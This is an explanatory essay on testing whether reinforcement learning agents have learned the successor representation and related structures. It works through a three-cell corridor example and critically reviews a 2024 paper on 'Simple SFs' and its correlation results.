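# Testing whether reinforcement learning agents have learned known structures: comparing internal representations with exact solutions

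## Reinforcement learning agents and the structures that can be computed exactly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Most current agents are neural networks, which are large collections of numerical weights that training adjusts in small steps. Nobody sets the weights by hand, and an observer can infer little about what they represent from the agent's good behaviour. For example, an agent that walks straight to the exit of a maze may have learned either a list of turns or something like a map.

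In small artificial environments, where researchers wrote the rules and can list every situation that may arise, they can calculate exactly certain quantities that a competent agent might plausibly have learned. They can then check whether the activity inside the network resembles these quantities. Most environments don't allow such an exact comparison. The best-known quantity is the successor representation (SR), a table of how often the agent should expect to visit each place in the future. Others are the Laplacian representation, which describes each place by the smoothest patterns on the environment's graph of connections, and the belief state, which gives the exact probabilities of whatever the agent cannot observe.

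### States, policies and values

Reinforcement learning is usually formalised as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in one of a set of states, the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to the next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. Some states yield a numerical reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. In a gridworld, the states are cells, the actions are steps to neighbouring cells, and walls or edges block some steps.

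A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward t steps away has weight γ^t. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of these weighted future rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect of γ with a column of three cells between two exits, where only the lower exit gives a reward, which is 1. At γ = 0, only the step into that exit has any value. At γ = 0.9, the value of moving down falls from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81 with distance from the exit, so the agent has a reason to take the shortest path. Murphy also tries γ = 1, which keeps the values finite here because the reward can arrive only once. Moving up and moving down from the middle cell then have the same value, since the agent can still reach the goal eventually, so the agent can't use the values to choose between them.

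A neural network agent receives an encoding of the state, such as the coordinates of its cell or a picture of the grid, and passes it through layers of units. Each unit produces a number called its activation, and the last layer turns these numbers into preferences among the actions. The vector of activations at a chosen layer is the network's representation of that state. In a gridworld, an experimenter can place the agent in each cell and record the vector, producing a table with one row per cell and one column per unit.

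These exact calculations are practical only in small environments. Murphy notes that the computation required often grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, and becomes intractable when a state is a combination of several variables. A ten-by-ten grid has 100 cells, so its table of expected visits has 10,000 entries, which a laptop can easily handle. Adding ten objects that can each be present or absent increases the number of states to 102,400 and the number of entries to more than ten billion.

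### The successor representation

The idea goes back to Dayan (1993), who argued in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* that what an agent learns about one state should carry over to another to the degree that their successors are similar, and that states with similar successors should have similar representations. Physical closeness is a poor guide to whether two states have similar successors. In *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, Vértes and Sahani (2019) give the example of two cells on either side of a barrier, which have nearly the same coordinates but may have very different values.

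To define the SR, first fix a policy. Averaging the environment's transition probabilities over the actions that the policy would choose gives the transition matrix T, whose entry (s, s') is the probability of moving from s to s' in one step. The SR then describes each state, in the wording of *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by "the expected discounted number of visits" to its successor states. As a formula:

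M(s, s') = E[ 1{s₀ = s'} + γ·1{s₁ = s'} + γ²·1{s₂ = s'} + … | s₀ = s ]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states at successive steps, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The count includes step 0, so a state always has at least one visit to itself.

The closed form takes only a few lines. The expectation of 1{s_t = s'} is the probability of being in s' after exactly t steps, and that probability is the entry (s, s') of T^t, the matrix T multiplied by itself t times. So

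M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. This is a geometric series with a matrix in place of a number, and the schoolbook trick for summing such a series still works. Multiply the first n + 1 terms by (I − γT), and everything cancels except I − γ^(n+1)T^(n+1). The entries of T^(n+1) are probabilities, so they never exceed 1, while γ^(n+1) shrinks to nothing. In the limit (I − γT)M = I, and therefore

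M = (I − γT)^-1.

Each row of M shows where the agent is likely to go from one state, and each column shows which states are likely to lead to one destination. *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation* interprets the matrix this way for an animal running along a track. It reports earlier work in which each row resembles the activity of a population of hippocampal neurons at one location, and each column resembles the activity of a single neuron across locations. A table of network activations has the same layout if each row is a location and each column is a unit.

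Put the reward of each state into a vector r. The expected reward t steps from now is T^t r, so the vector of values is v = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = Mr. Murphy derives the same result from Bellman's equation, v = r + γTv, in which the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Solving for v gives (I − γT)^-1 r. The value is therefore the product of M, which depends on the environment's dynamics and the policy, and r, which depends only on the reward. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) sets up the same matrix over state-action pairs and points out that when only the reward changes, M stays the same and a single multiplication gives the new values.

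An agent can learn M without knowing T by keeping an estimate of M and correcting it after every step. In the version that Vértes and Sahani describe, after a move from s to s', the agent shifts row s of the estimate slightly towards "one visit to s, plus γ times row s'". Many agents learn values by the same kind of rule, with predicted reward in place of predicted visits, so the SR is a reasonable thing to look for in a trained network. But researchers train many agents only to earn reward, with no training term that involves M, so experiments are needed to determine whether those networks learn something like M anyway.

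### A corridor of three cells

Take three cells in a row. The agent moves left or right with probability ½ each, and when it bumps into an end it stays where it is. The rows of T are (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). With γ = 0.5, inverting I − γT gives:

| Starting cell | Visits to cell 1 | Visits to cell 2 | Visits to cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.467 | 0.4 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
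| 3 | 0.133 | 0.4 | 1.467 |

The first row is a sum over time steps. The agent starts in cell 1, which contributes (1, 0, 0). After one step it is in cell 1 or cell 2 with equal chance, at weight 0.5, which adds (0.25, 0.25, 0). The second step adds (0.125, 0.0625, 0.0625), bringing the total to (1.375, 0.3125, 0.0625), already near the final row. Each row sums to 2 because the agent is always in one of the cells and the weights 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 2.

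If the agent collects a reward of 1 at every step it spends in cell 3, the vector r is (0, 0, 1) and Mr is the third column of M, so the values are 0.133, 0.4 and 1.467. The middle value satisfies Bellman's equation, because cell 2 has no reward of its own and half the average of 0.133 and 1.467 is 0.4. If cells 1 and 2 also give a reward of −0.1 per visit, the same M gives values of −0.053, 0.24 and 1.413. A random walker that starts in cell 1 can then expect to lose slightly more than it gains, after discounting.

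### The target depends on the policy and on γ

These numbers depend on how the agent moves as well as on the corridor. If the agent always moves right instead of wandering, the rows of M become (1, 0.5, 0.5), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2). The expected visits from cell 1 to cell 3 nearly quadruple, those from cell 3 to cell 1 drop to zero, and the matrix is no longer symmetric.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in the example maze in *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024). For one cell on the shortest path to the goal, the SR entry from the agent's position rises from 0.16 under a random policy to 0.66 under the optimal one. For a cell close to the agent, the entry falls from 5.97 to 1.0 in the version of the figure that Murphy reprints, because a random walker keeps returning to its own neighbourhood, while an agent heading for the goal passes through once.

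This matters for trained agents because training changes the policy, and Yu and Lengyel (2026) describe SRs as "inherently policy dependent" in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*. They trained agents in a four-room gridworld to reach one goal, with a shortest path of 10 steps from the start, and then a second goal 18 steps away. They measured the change in each agent's SR matrix between the two tasks as the squared size of the difference divided by the squared size of the first matrix. Over 20 random seeds per method, the ordinary SR changed significantly more than their hierarchical variant, which predicts visits over longer stretches of behaviour instead of single moves. The walls were the same in both tasks, so an experimenter who reports that a network matches the SR of this environment also has to specify whether the SR is for a random walk, the optimal policy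 or the network's own policy.

M also depends on the choice of discount factor. At γ = 0, M is the identity matrix and contains no information about future states. For the random walk in the corridor, the first row of M is (1.467, 0.4, 0.133) at γ = 0.5 and (4.357, 3.103, 2.539) at γ = 0.9. From cell 1, the entry for cell 1 is eleven times the entry for cell 3 at γ = 0.5, but less than twice as large at γ = 0.9. The order of the entries is the same in both matrices, so a rank correlation would not distinguish them.

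Definitions also differ on whether to count the current state as a visit. Carvalho and colleagues leave it out by subtracting I from the matrix. Murphy also starts counting at the next state, with a formula that differs from theirs by a factor of γ. Multiplying every entry by a constant doesn't change a correlation, but subtracting I can. In the corridor, it changes the middle row from (0.4, 1.2, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), so the cell's own entry goes from the largest in its row to the smallest. Two laboratories testing the same network against "the successor representation" could get different scores for this reason alone.

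### Successor features

The SR needs one column for every state, which rules it out for large or continuous environments. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017) generalised it in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each transition by a vector φ of d features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, φ·w. The successor features ψ are the expected discounted sum of the feature vectors the agent will meet, and the value is ψ·w. If φ has a separate coordinate for every possible transition, equal to 1 when that transition occurs and 0 otherwise, ψ is a table of expected occurrences, so the idea of the SR is a special case.

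When features describe states instead of transitions, and the current state is counted as before, the successor features are M multiplied by the table of features. If the corridor has two features, "at an end" and "in the middle", the successor features are (1.6, 0.4) for cell 1, (0.8, 1.2) for cell 2 and (1.6, 0.4) for cell 3. This reduces three numbers per cell to two, but cells 1 and 3 now have the same successor features, so no choice of weights can express a reward that is only in cell 3.

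The features in that example had names, but features often have none in practice because an agent can learn them from data, as Barreto and colleagues point out. Column 3 of the SR represents visits to cell 3 by definition, whereas the meaning of coordinate 3 of a learned feature vector depends on training. Replacing the features φ with Aφ, for any invertible matrix A, and adjusting the weights to match leaves every reward and value unchanged but can change the individual coordinates of ψ. Two equally good agents can therefore differ in every coordinate. A comparison between learned successor features and an exact target must use quantities that this change of coordinates does not affect, or a decoder that reverses it.

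### Comparing a network with the exact solution

The experimenter first computes the target by choosing a policy and a γ, writing down T and solving for M. If the policy is the agent's own, T comes directly from its action probabilities in each cell. The calculation must account for episodes ending. If the corridor's episode stopped as soon as the agent collected its reward in cell 3, the first row of M for the random walk would be (1.455, 0.364, 0.091), which sums to less than 2 because runs that have ended add no further visits.

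The next step is to collect the activations, one vector for every state at a chosen layer. A layer of 64 units gives 64 numbers per cell, while the corridor's M gives three, so researchers can't subtract one table from the other. Some train a probe, a small model that predicts the exact quantity from the activations. Others measure the distance between each pair of cells, both in the activations and in M, and correlate the two lists of distances. Deciding which of these measures to trust is a separate problem. Yu and Lengyel do something close to the probe. They compute the optimal value functions for their two goals exactly, by dynamic programming, and report how much of the variation in those functions a set of components from the learned SR can reconstruct. However, they test a learned table of predictions, not the hidden layer of a network.

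The experimenter then repeats the whole measurement on an untrained network with the same architecture and its initial random weights, because a network can agree with the SR before it has learned anything. In the corridor, the rows of M for neighbouring cells are 1.36 apart, and the rows for the two end cells are 1.89 apart. If the network receives the cell's number (1, 2 or 3) as its input, a first layer that only multiplies this number by random weights will also place neighbours closer together than the two ends, so the order of its distances matches the SR perfectly. If the input were a separate on-off signal for each cell, all three pairs would start out equally far apart, and the untrained network would match the SR only by chance. The trained network's score is therefore hard to interpret without the untrained network's score, preferably for several random initialisations.

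Comparing the scores of the trained and untrained networks also requires deciding which matrix to use for each. An untrained network tends to act more or less at random and a trained one does not, so each has its own T and M. Scoring both networks against the same matrix shows whether training moved the activations towards that structure. If each network is scored against its own matrix, a rise in the score may come from the change of matrix.

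### Encoding, training and use

A good match can support three different claims, which need different evidence. One is that the network encodes the structure, meaning that the structure can be read from the activations. This may be a weak claim in a small gridworld. With enough units and an on-off signal for each cell, random weights will usually make the activation vectors of the three cells linearly independent. A linear probe trained on all three cells can then output the rows of M exactly, but it could be trained to output any other table of numbers for those cells just as exactly. Its success therefore shows only that the layer distinguishes the cells. Testing the probe on cells left out of its training is more demanding, and so is comparing distances, which leaves less room for fitting.

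Another claim is that training produced the structure. Comparing the trained agent with an untrained baseline tests this, but even a large gain over the baseline does not show which part of training was responsible. Reward may have shaped the layer, or the structure may have come from the agent seeing some cells far more often than others.

An agent that encodes the structure may not use it, and its performance cannot show whether it does. In the corridor with the reward in cell 3, a network that outputs "right" for every input is optimal, and its hidden layers could match M closely without affecting any action. Even if the agent does use the structure, training may not have created the encoding, because a trained output layer can use a hidden layer whose weights are still random.

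To test whether an agent uses what a layer encodes, an experimenter can change the layer's activations and predict how the agent will respond. For example, if the reward is moved to cell 2, the agent should go right from cell 1 and left from cell 3. The experimenter then swaps the activations for these two end cells. If the agent now turns towards the wall, its behaviour depends on what that layer encodes. However, this shows only that the agent relies on knowing which cell it is in. To show that it relies on M, the experimenter would have to alter the predicted visits while leaving the encoded identity of the cell intact, and find that the agent's choices change as the altered predictions imply.

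## Successor features learned from pixels

The corridor's features were chosen in advance: each cell was either at an end or in the middle. An agent that receives only images has to learn the features φ at the same time as the successor features ψ that predict them. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this and compares ψ before and after training with the exact SR of two gridworlds.

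The network has a layer intended for successor features, which most reinforcement learning agents lack. But that layer is trained from reward alone, with no term for future visits or features. It is therefore an open question whether the trained layer resembles the SR.

### How the usual loss collapses

The usual way to learn successor features is to penalise inconsistent predictions. When the agent takes action A in state S and arrives in S′, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

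L = ½‖φ(S′) + γψ(S′, a) − ψ(S, A)‖²

where a is the next action under the policy. This is the correction rule for the SR with features in place of visits. It works well when φ is fixed. But when the network learns φ as well, training can also reduce the loss by making φ easier to predict.

Chua and colleagues set φ and ψ to constants, c₁ and c₂, for every image. The expression inside the norm becomes c₁ + γc₂ − c₂, which is zero whenever c₁ = (1 − γ)c₂. With their discount factor of 0.99, this means ψ is 100 times φ. The loss is then zero on every transition in every environment, even though φ and ψ don't depend on the image, a failure they call representation collapse.

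The discounted sum of c₁ over an infinite future is c₁/(1 − γ), which equals c₂, so the collapsed ψ is the exact successor feature vector for a constant φ. The problem is in φ, because no weighted sum of constant features can equal 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. A network can therefore satisfy the definition of successor features perfectly while containing no information about its environment.

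The algebra proves that a useless solution with zero loss exists, but not that training finds it. To test whether it does, Chua and colleagues trained an agent with the usual loss in a two-room gridworld. The agent learned a suboptimal policy, and its successor features scored poorly on two standard measures of clustering. The average cosine similarity between pairs of successor features also approached 1, so the vectors pointed in almost the same direction. This similarity is weak evidence by itself, because at γ = 0.99 the rows of a genuine SR can be almost parallel too. For the random walk in the three-cell corridor, the exact rows for the two end cells have a cosine similarity of 0.999. The poor policy and clustering are better signs that something went wrong.

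Other researchers had already found ways to prevent collapse, and Chua and colleagues used several of them as competitors:

- A reconstruction agent must also predict the next image from φ, so φ has to retain information about the image.
- An orthogonality agent has an extra loss term that makes the features of different states dissimilar.
- A random-features agent keeps φ fixed at its random initial form and learns only ψ.
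- A pre-trained agent, called APS, learns its features before it sees any reward.
- An agent with three losses keeps the usual loss and adds the two described below.

### Two losses based on reward

Chua and colleagues drop the usual loss. In their network, a convolutional encoder turns an 84 × 84 colour image into a vector, and dividing this vector by its length gives φ. A second part combines the encoder's output with w, the vector of reward weights, and produces a ψ of 256 numbers for each action. The product ψ·w is the Q-value, the expected discounted reward after taking that action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally takes a random one.

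Two losses train this network:

L_w = ½(R − φ(S′)·w)²

L_ψ = ½(R + γ·max ψ(S′, a′)·w − ψ(S, A)·w)²

Here R is the reward for the move, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The first loss trains only the reward weights w. The second trains ψ and the encoder, using the standard loss of Q-learning, a common method for learning action values. In effect, this is a Q-learning agent whose final weights come from predicting immediate rewards. Chua and colleagues call its features "Simple SFs".

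Constant features no longer give zero loss. If φ and ψ were the same for every image, all Q-values would equal a single number q. On an ordinary move the reward is 0 and the target is γq, so the error is zero only if q = 0. But if q = 0, the move into the goal has a target of 1 and an error of 1. The loss from collapsed features can still be small: if one move in a hundred reaches the goal, the average L_ψ at q = 0 is only 0.005. Training can reduce it further by making the features differ between images.

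This protection for φ is indirect. L_w never changes φ, because training treats φ as a constant in that loss (a stop-gradient). Chua and colleagues added the stop-gradient because most rewards in these mazes are 0, and a network could predict them by shrinking φ towards zero. In a 3D maze, agents without it learned worse. So φ avoids collapse only because it shares an encoder with ψ, which has to distinguish states that differ in value.

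### Does minimising these losses produce successor features?

Chua and colleagues claim that their method "ultimately produces true SFs", equivalent to those from the usual loss, and they support this with a proof sketch for a small table of states, their Proposition 1. It begins with the error vector of the usual loss,

δ = φ(S′) + γψ(S′, a′) − ψ(S, A).

The gradient of the usual loss with respect to ψ(S, A) is −δ, so each update moves ψ in the direction of δ and corrects all 256 coordinates. For the new loss, the gradient is −(R + γψ(S′, a′)·w − ψ(S, A)·w)w. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and L_w is close to zero, R can be replaced by φ(S′)·w, and the gradient becomes −(δ·w)w. This is the usual gradient projected onto w, up to a scale factor, as Chua and colleagues describe it.

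The paper concludes that minimising the new losses also minimises the usual one, but this doesn't follow, because L_ψ depends only on the component of δ along w. True successor features do minimise L_ψ, since δ·w is zero when δ is zero. But δ·w is also zero whenever δ is perpendicular to w, however large δ is.

The corridor provides a counterexample. Suppose the agent always moves right, γ is 0.5, each cell has its own on-off feature, and only cell 3 gives a reward, so that w = (0, 0, 1). If visits count from the current step, as in the earlier calculation, the true successor features are the rows of M. Compare them with a table that has zeros in the first two columns:

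| Cell | True successor features | Alternative | Value from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | 2 |

Both tables give the correct values, so both give zero loss when the loss depends only on ψ·w. But the alternative table contains no predictions about cells 1 and 2. Its usual loss would be above zero, because it predicts no visits to cell 1 even when the agent starts there.

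When ψ has 256 coordinates, L_ψ constrains one direction and leaves the other 255 free. In the tabular setting of the proof, every update adds a multiple of w to ψ, so if w stayed fixed, ψ would keep its random initial values in the other directions. A real network is less restricted, because its states share weights and w changes during learning. These effects may organise the other directions usefully, but the proof doesn't show that they do, so whether the trained ψ resembles the SR has to be measured.

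### The comparison with the exact SR

Chua and colleagues built two 10 × 10 gridworlds in Minigrid, a software package for simple mazes. In Center-Wall, a vertical wall divides the grid. In the first task, the passage through the wall is at the bottom and the goal is in the top left corner. In the second, the passage is at the top and the goal is in the bottom right corner. In Inverted-LWalls, two L-shaped walls leave one central path that the agent must use, and the goal alternates between the left and right sides. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right, and it earns a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. It receives a picture of the whole grid in the full view and of only its surroundings in the partial view. Chua and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps per task and ran every experiment with five random seeds.

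They computed the exact SR as (I − γT)^-1, with T taken from the policy. They then measured Spearman correlations between the learned successor features and this SR for each position and heading of the agent. They adjusted the results for how often the agent chose each action and reached each position and heading. They used a rank correlation because the entries of an SR are not normally distributed.

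A correlation requires two lists of equal length, but Chua and colleagues don't state what the two lists were or how they matched the features to the SR. The feature vector has 256 numbers for each action. A row of the SR has one number per state, which means at most 100 if states are cells and at most 400 if they are combinations of cell and heading. Pairing feature 1 with state 1, feature 2 with state 2 and so on would make no sense, because the order of learned features is arbitrary. They may instead have compared similarities, testing whether positions with similar features also have similar rows in the SR. The scores of the untrained networks fit this better, because their averages are all positive and an arbitrary pairing should give values around zero. This is only a guess, but the paper links to a code repository where readers can look for the answer.

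The adjustment is also hard to reconstruct, because the appendix refers readers to the main text for an outline that isn't there. If the adjustment is a weighted average over positions, the results are still on the usual scale of a correlation. If Chua and colleagues scaled down the correlation at rarely visited positions, the published correlations are lower than the raw ones. The timing also differs slightly, since their successor features begin with the next state, while (I − γT)^-1 includes the current one.

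Neither the paper nor Chua's blog post, also called *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, states whether the untrained network's SR comes from its own policy or from the policy it later learned. In the post, Chua explains that T comes from the same policy as the successor features, which suggests that each agent has its own SR. The choice of policy could matter a great deal, because an untrained network might happen to prefer turning left in every state. If it always acted on that preference, it would spin on the spot, and at γ = 0.99 its SR would show about 25 discounted visits to each of the four headings in its cell and none to any other cell. After training, the SR would show a path to the goal, and this change of target could account for part of the difference in correlation. Chua and colleagues also don't specify when they took the "after" measurement in Center-Wall, which matters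 because the two tasks have different walls.

### The correlations

Chua and colleagues report the following means and standard deviations for Center-Wall:

| Agent | Partial view: before | After | Difference | Full view: before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple SF | 0.24 ± 0.09 | 0.32 ± 0.08 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.11 ± 0.09 | 0.33 ± 0.07 | 0.22 ± 0.13 |
| Three losses | 0.21 ± 0.08 | 0.34 ± 0.08 | 0.13 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.07 | 0.26 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.11 |
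| Orthogonality | 0.24 ± 0.10 | 0.29 ± 0.09 | 0.04 ± 0.10 | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.34 ± 0.08 | 0.22 ± 0.14 |
| Reconstruction | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 0.29 ± 0.08 | 0.05 ± 0.09 | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.10 ± 0.04 | −0.01 ± 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.25 ± 0.10 | 0.29 ± 0.10 | 0.03 ± 0.07 | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.04 | −0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Pre-trained (APS) | 0.21 ± 0.07 | 0.17 ± 0.04 | −0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.13 ± 0.04 |

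The results for Inverted-LWalls are similar:

| Agent | Partial view: before | After | Difference | Full view: before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple SF | 0.26 ± 0.10 | 0.34 ± 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.11 | 0.11 ± 0.09 | 0.33 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.11 |
| Three losses | 0.22 ± 0.09 | 0.29 ± 0.08 | 0.06 ± 0.11 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.17 ± 0.12 |
| Orthogonality | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.12 | 0.11 ± 0.09 | 0.32 ± 0.06 | 0.20 ± 0.13 |
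| Reconstruction | 0.26 ± 0.10 | 0.30 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.09 | 0.11 ± 0.08 | 0.10 ± 0.03 | −0.01 ± 0.07 |
| Random features | 0.25 ± 0.10 | 0.26 ± 0.10 | 0.01 ± 0.08 | 0.11 ± 0.09 | 0.09 ± 0.04 | −0.01 ± 0.08 |
| Pre-trained (APS) | 0.19 ± 0.07 | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.00 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.14 ± 0.06 |

In their caption for the Center-Wall results, Chua and colleagues write that their agent, Simple SF, has the highest correlation and improves the most in the partial view. But in their results, the agent with three losses has a higher correlation (0.34 against 0.32) and improves more (0.13 against 0.07). A gap of 0.02 means little when the standard deviations are 0.08, but so do Simple SF's small leads elsewhere. The corresponding claim for Inverted-LWalls does match the table, where Simple SF leads by 0.04 in the partial view and 0.01 in the full view.

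The agent with three losses trains on the successor-feature equation directly. If that equation were the main source of the match with the SR, this agent should have the highest correlation in all four conditions. It has the highest in only one and trails Simple SF in the other three, so leaving out the usual loss doesn't seem to have reduced Simple SF's resemblance to the SR by much.

Chua and colleagues conclude that their method, Simple SF, "correlates well" with the exact SR. After training, the rank correlations are between 0.32 and 0.34, so a straight-line fit to one set of ranks would explain roughly a tenth of the variation in the other. "Well" overstates this result. It is more accurate to say that the correlation is higher after training than before, though the strength of even that claim depends on the view.

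In the partial view, most of the match was present before training. The untrained Simple SF network scored 0.24 in Center-Wall, three quarters of its final score, and 0.26 in Inverted-LWalls. The random-features agent, whose φ is never trained, finished at 0.29 in Center-Wall, only 0.03 below Simple SF. Nearby positions probably give similar partial views, so even random weights would produce similar activations for them.

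The full view gives stronger evidence, because Simple SF's score tripled from 0.11 to 0.33 in both mazes while the scores of the reconstruction and random-features agents stayed the same or fell. Chua and colleagues attribute the reconstruction agent's poor performance in this view to the fact that only a few pixels change as the agent moves. This may also explain the low starting scores, since an untrained encoder will give almost the same output for almost identical pictures. Training had to make the network sensitive to the few pixels that matter, and the resulting features were closer to the SR. However, the orthogonality agent improved just as much, so the effect isn't specific to the two new losses. If each agent is compared with its own SR, the weaker agents' scores also depend on the poorer policies that determine those SRs.

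How reliable these differences are depends on what the ± figures measure. Chua and colleagues call them standard deviations of the correlations but don't state whether they cover positions, seeds or both. Positions seem more likely, because *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* also includes plots of the correlations "for all positions". In that case, a difference of 0.07 ± 0.10 would mean that the correlation fell at about a quarter of the positions, if the distribution is roughly bell-shaped. If the figures cover the five seeds instead, the mean difference of 0.07 is only about one and a half standard errors from zero, too little to rule out that training had no effect. The difference of 0.22 ± 0.13 in the full view would then be nearly four standard errors from zero.

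The tables also give no correlations for the hidden layer of an ordinary Q-learning network, which would help with interpretation. Chua and colleagues trained such a network (a Double DQN), with a similar architecture and number of parameters, and compare its rewards with those of Simple SF. Simple SF is itself a Q-learner, so some of its correlation with the SR could come from learning values. Values tend to rise smoothly towards the goal, so positions close together on the route will usually have both similar values and similar rows in the SR. If the hidden layer of the DQN also reached 0.33, there would be little reason to attribute the correlation to the successor-feature design. Another useful test would be to remove the component of ψ along w, which carries the value, and correlate what remains with the SR.

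### The decoder and the clusters

Chua and colleagues ran a second comparison that avoids the problem of unequal lengths. They trained a small non-linear decoder to output the exact SR from the successor features learned in Center-Wall, and measured its mean squared error. The error was consistently small for Simple SF in both views. For the reconstruction and random-features agents, it was small in the partial view and large in the full view, a pattern similar to that of the correlations.

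A non-linear decoder is a lenient test for the same reason as the linear probe in the corridor: it can succeed whenever the features differ between states. Chua and colleagues don't mention holding out states from the decoder's training or scoring untrained networks. The good results therefore show only that ψ distinguishes the states of the maze, which a collapsed network would not do. The poor results are more informative because they suggest that, without a suitable training signal, features learned from the full view are so similar across states that even a flexible decoder separates them poorly.

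Chua and colleagues checked the features visually with UMAP, a method that places high-dimensional vectors on a flat map and tries to keep similar ones together. They coloured each point by its location in the maze. In the full view of Center-Wall, only Simple SF and the orthogonality agent formed clear clusters of neighbouring locations after training. But they warn several times that well-clustered features "may not always translate to effective policy learning", and give orthogonality as the main example.

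Their performance results support the warning. In the main experiments, each agent learned two tasks in sequence, then both again, and lost its stored experience at every switch. Agents with extra constraints on φ, including orthogonality, clearly struggled to learn, while Simple SF did at least as well as the other agents. Yet the orthogonality agent matched Simple SF in the full-view correlations, at 0.34 against 0.33. The agent with three losses had the highest correlation in the partial view of Center-Wall, but it learned less stably in that maze than Simple SF did. When agents kept their stored experience, though, the orthogonality agent slightly outperformed Simple SF in the full view of Inverted-LWalls, after a slow start.

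A good match with the SR doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the SR describes where a policy leads, whether or not the policy is good. An agent that spins on the spot could have features that perfectly match the SR of spinning. Even features that match the SR of a good policy are useless with the wrong reward weights, because the agent chooses its actions by ψ·w.

That formula also limits what the correlations can show about whether the agent uses the structure it encodes. Unlike the hidden layer of an ordinary agent, ψ feeds directly into the choice of action, so the agent certainly uses ψ. But for a given w, only the component of ψ along w affects the choice. The correlation with the SR may come from the other directions, in which case the encoded structure has no effect on the agent's current behaviour. That structure might still help later if the reward moved and w changed with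 it, which was the original reason for learning successor features. Chua and colleagues did find better transfer to later tasks, but they didn't test whether the agents or positions with higher correlations transferred better.

### The 2026 follow-up

In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), from the same group, trained ψ and w with the same two losses in environments that change gradually. Their agent keeps several copies of ψ's parameters in a chain. Ordinary learning changes only the first copy. After each update, every copy moves slightly towards its neighbours, and copies further along the chain move more slowly, so they retain what the agent learned longer ago. In these environments, methods that protect earlier learning outperformed methods that reset parts of the network, and protecting successor features worked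 better than protecting Q-values.

The follow-up uses a 3D maze and simulated bodies instead of the two gridworlds. In the maze, random actions replace the agent's own with a probability that drifts over time, and the mass of the simulated bodies also drifts. Chua, Precup and Richards list four contributions, none of which is a comparison with an exact SR. They measure how much the agent draws on the fast and slow copies of its successor features, but this can't show whether any copy predicts future visits. They could have repeated the earlier check in a slippery version of Center-Wall, since T and M are easy to recompute for each probability of slipping.

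## Laplacian eigenvectors in gridworlds

Chua and colleagues trained a layer on reward and then measured whether it resembled the SR. Researchers who study the Laplacian representation instead write down a loss whose exact minimum is that representation, train a network on that loss, and measure how close the network gets. These experiments test whether a network trained on samples reaches a solution that the experimenter already knows, and even that was difficult to measure properly. They can't show that an agent learning a task would develop the representation by itself, because the network receives no reward and its data usually come from an agent that moves at random.

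### Smooth patterns on the graph of states

Treat every state as a point and connect two states if the agent can move between them. If a random walk is as likely to go from s to s′ as from s′ to s, the matrix T is symmetric, and the graph Laplacian is L = I − T. Let x be a vector that assigns a number to each state. Then

xᵀLx = Σ T(s, s′)·(x(s) − x(s′))²,

where the sum counts each pair of states once. The result is small when x changes little across the moves that the agent makes often. An eigenvector of L is a vector that L merely rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For an eigenvector of length 1, xᵀLx equals the eigenvalue, so the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues are the smoothest patterns.

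The three-cell corridor has three eigenvectors:

| Eigenvector (cells 1, 2, 3) | Eigenvalue of T | Eigenvalue of L | Eigenvalue of M at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.333 |
| (1, −2, 1) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The constant eigenvector is perfectly smooth but contains no information about position. The next eigenvector falls steadily from one end of the corridor to the other, and the last one changes direction in the middle.

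In a larger environment, the smooth eigenvectors reflect how walls divide the space. Suppose a single door connects two large rooms. A pattern that is positive in one room and negative in the other has to change only at the door, which the agent rarely crosses, so its eigenvalue is small. Later eigenvectors divide the rooms into smaller regions. The Laplacian representation of a state s is the list of its entries in the d smoothest eigenvectors, (e₁[s], …, e_d[s]). *The Laplacian in RL* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2018) illustrates the benefit of this representation with a two-room gridworld, where cells separated only by the wall are far apart in the representation.

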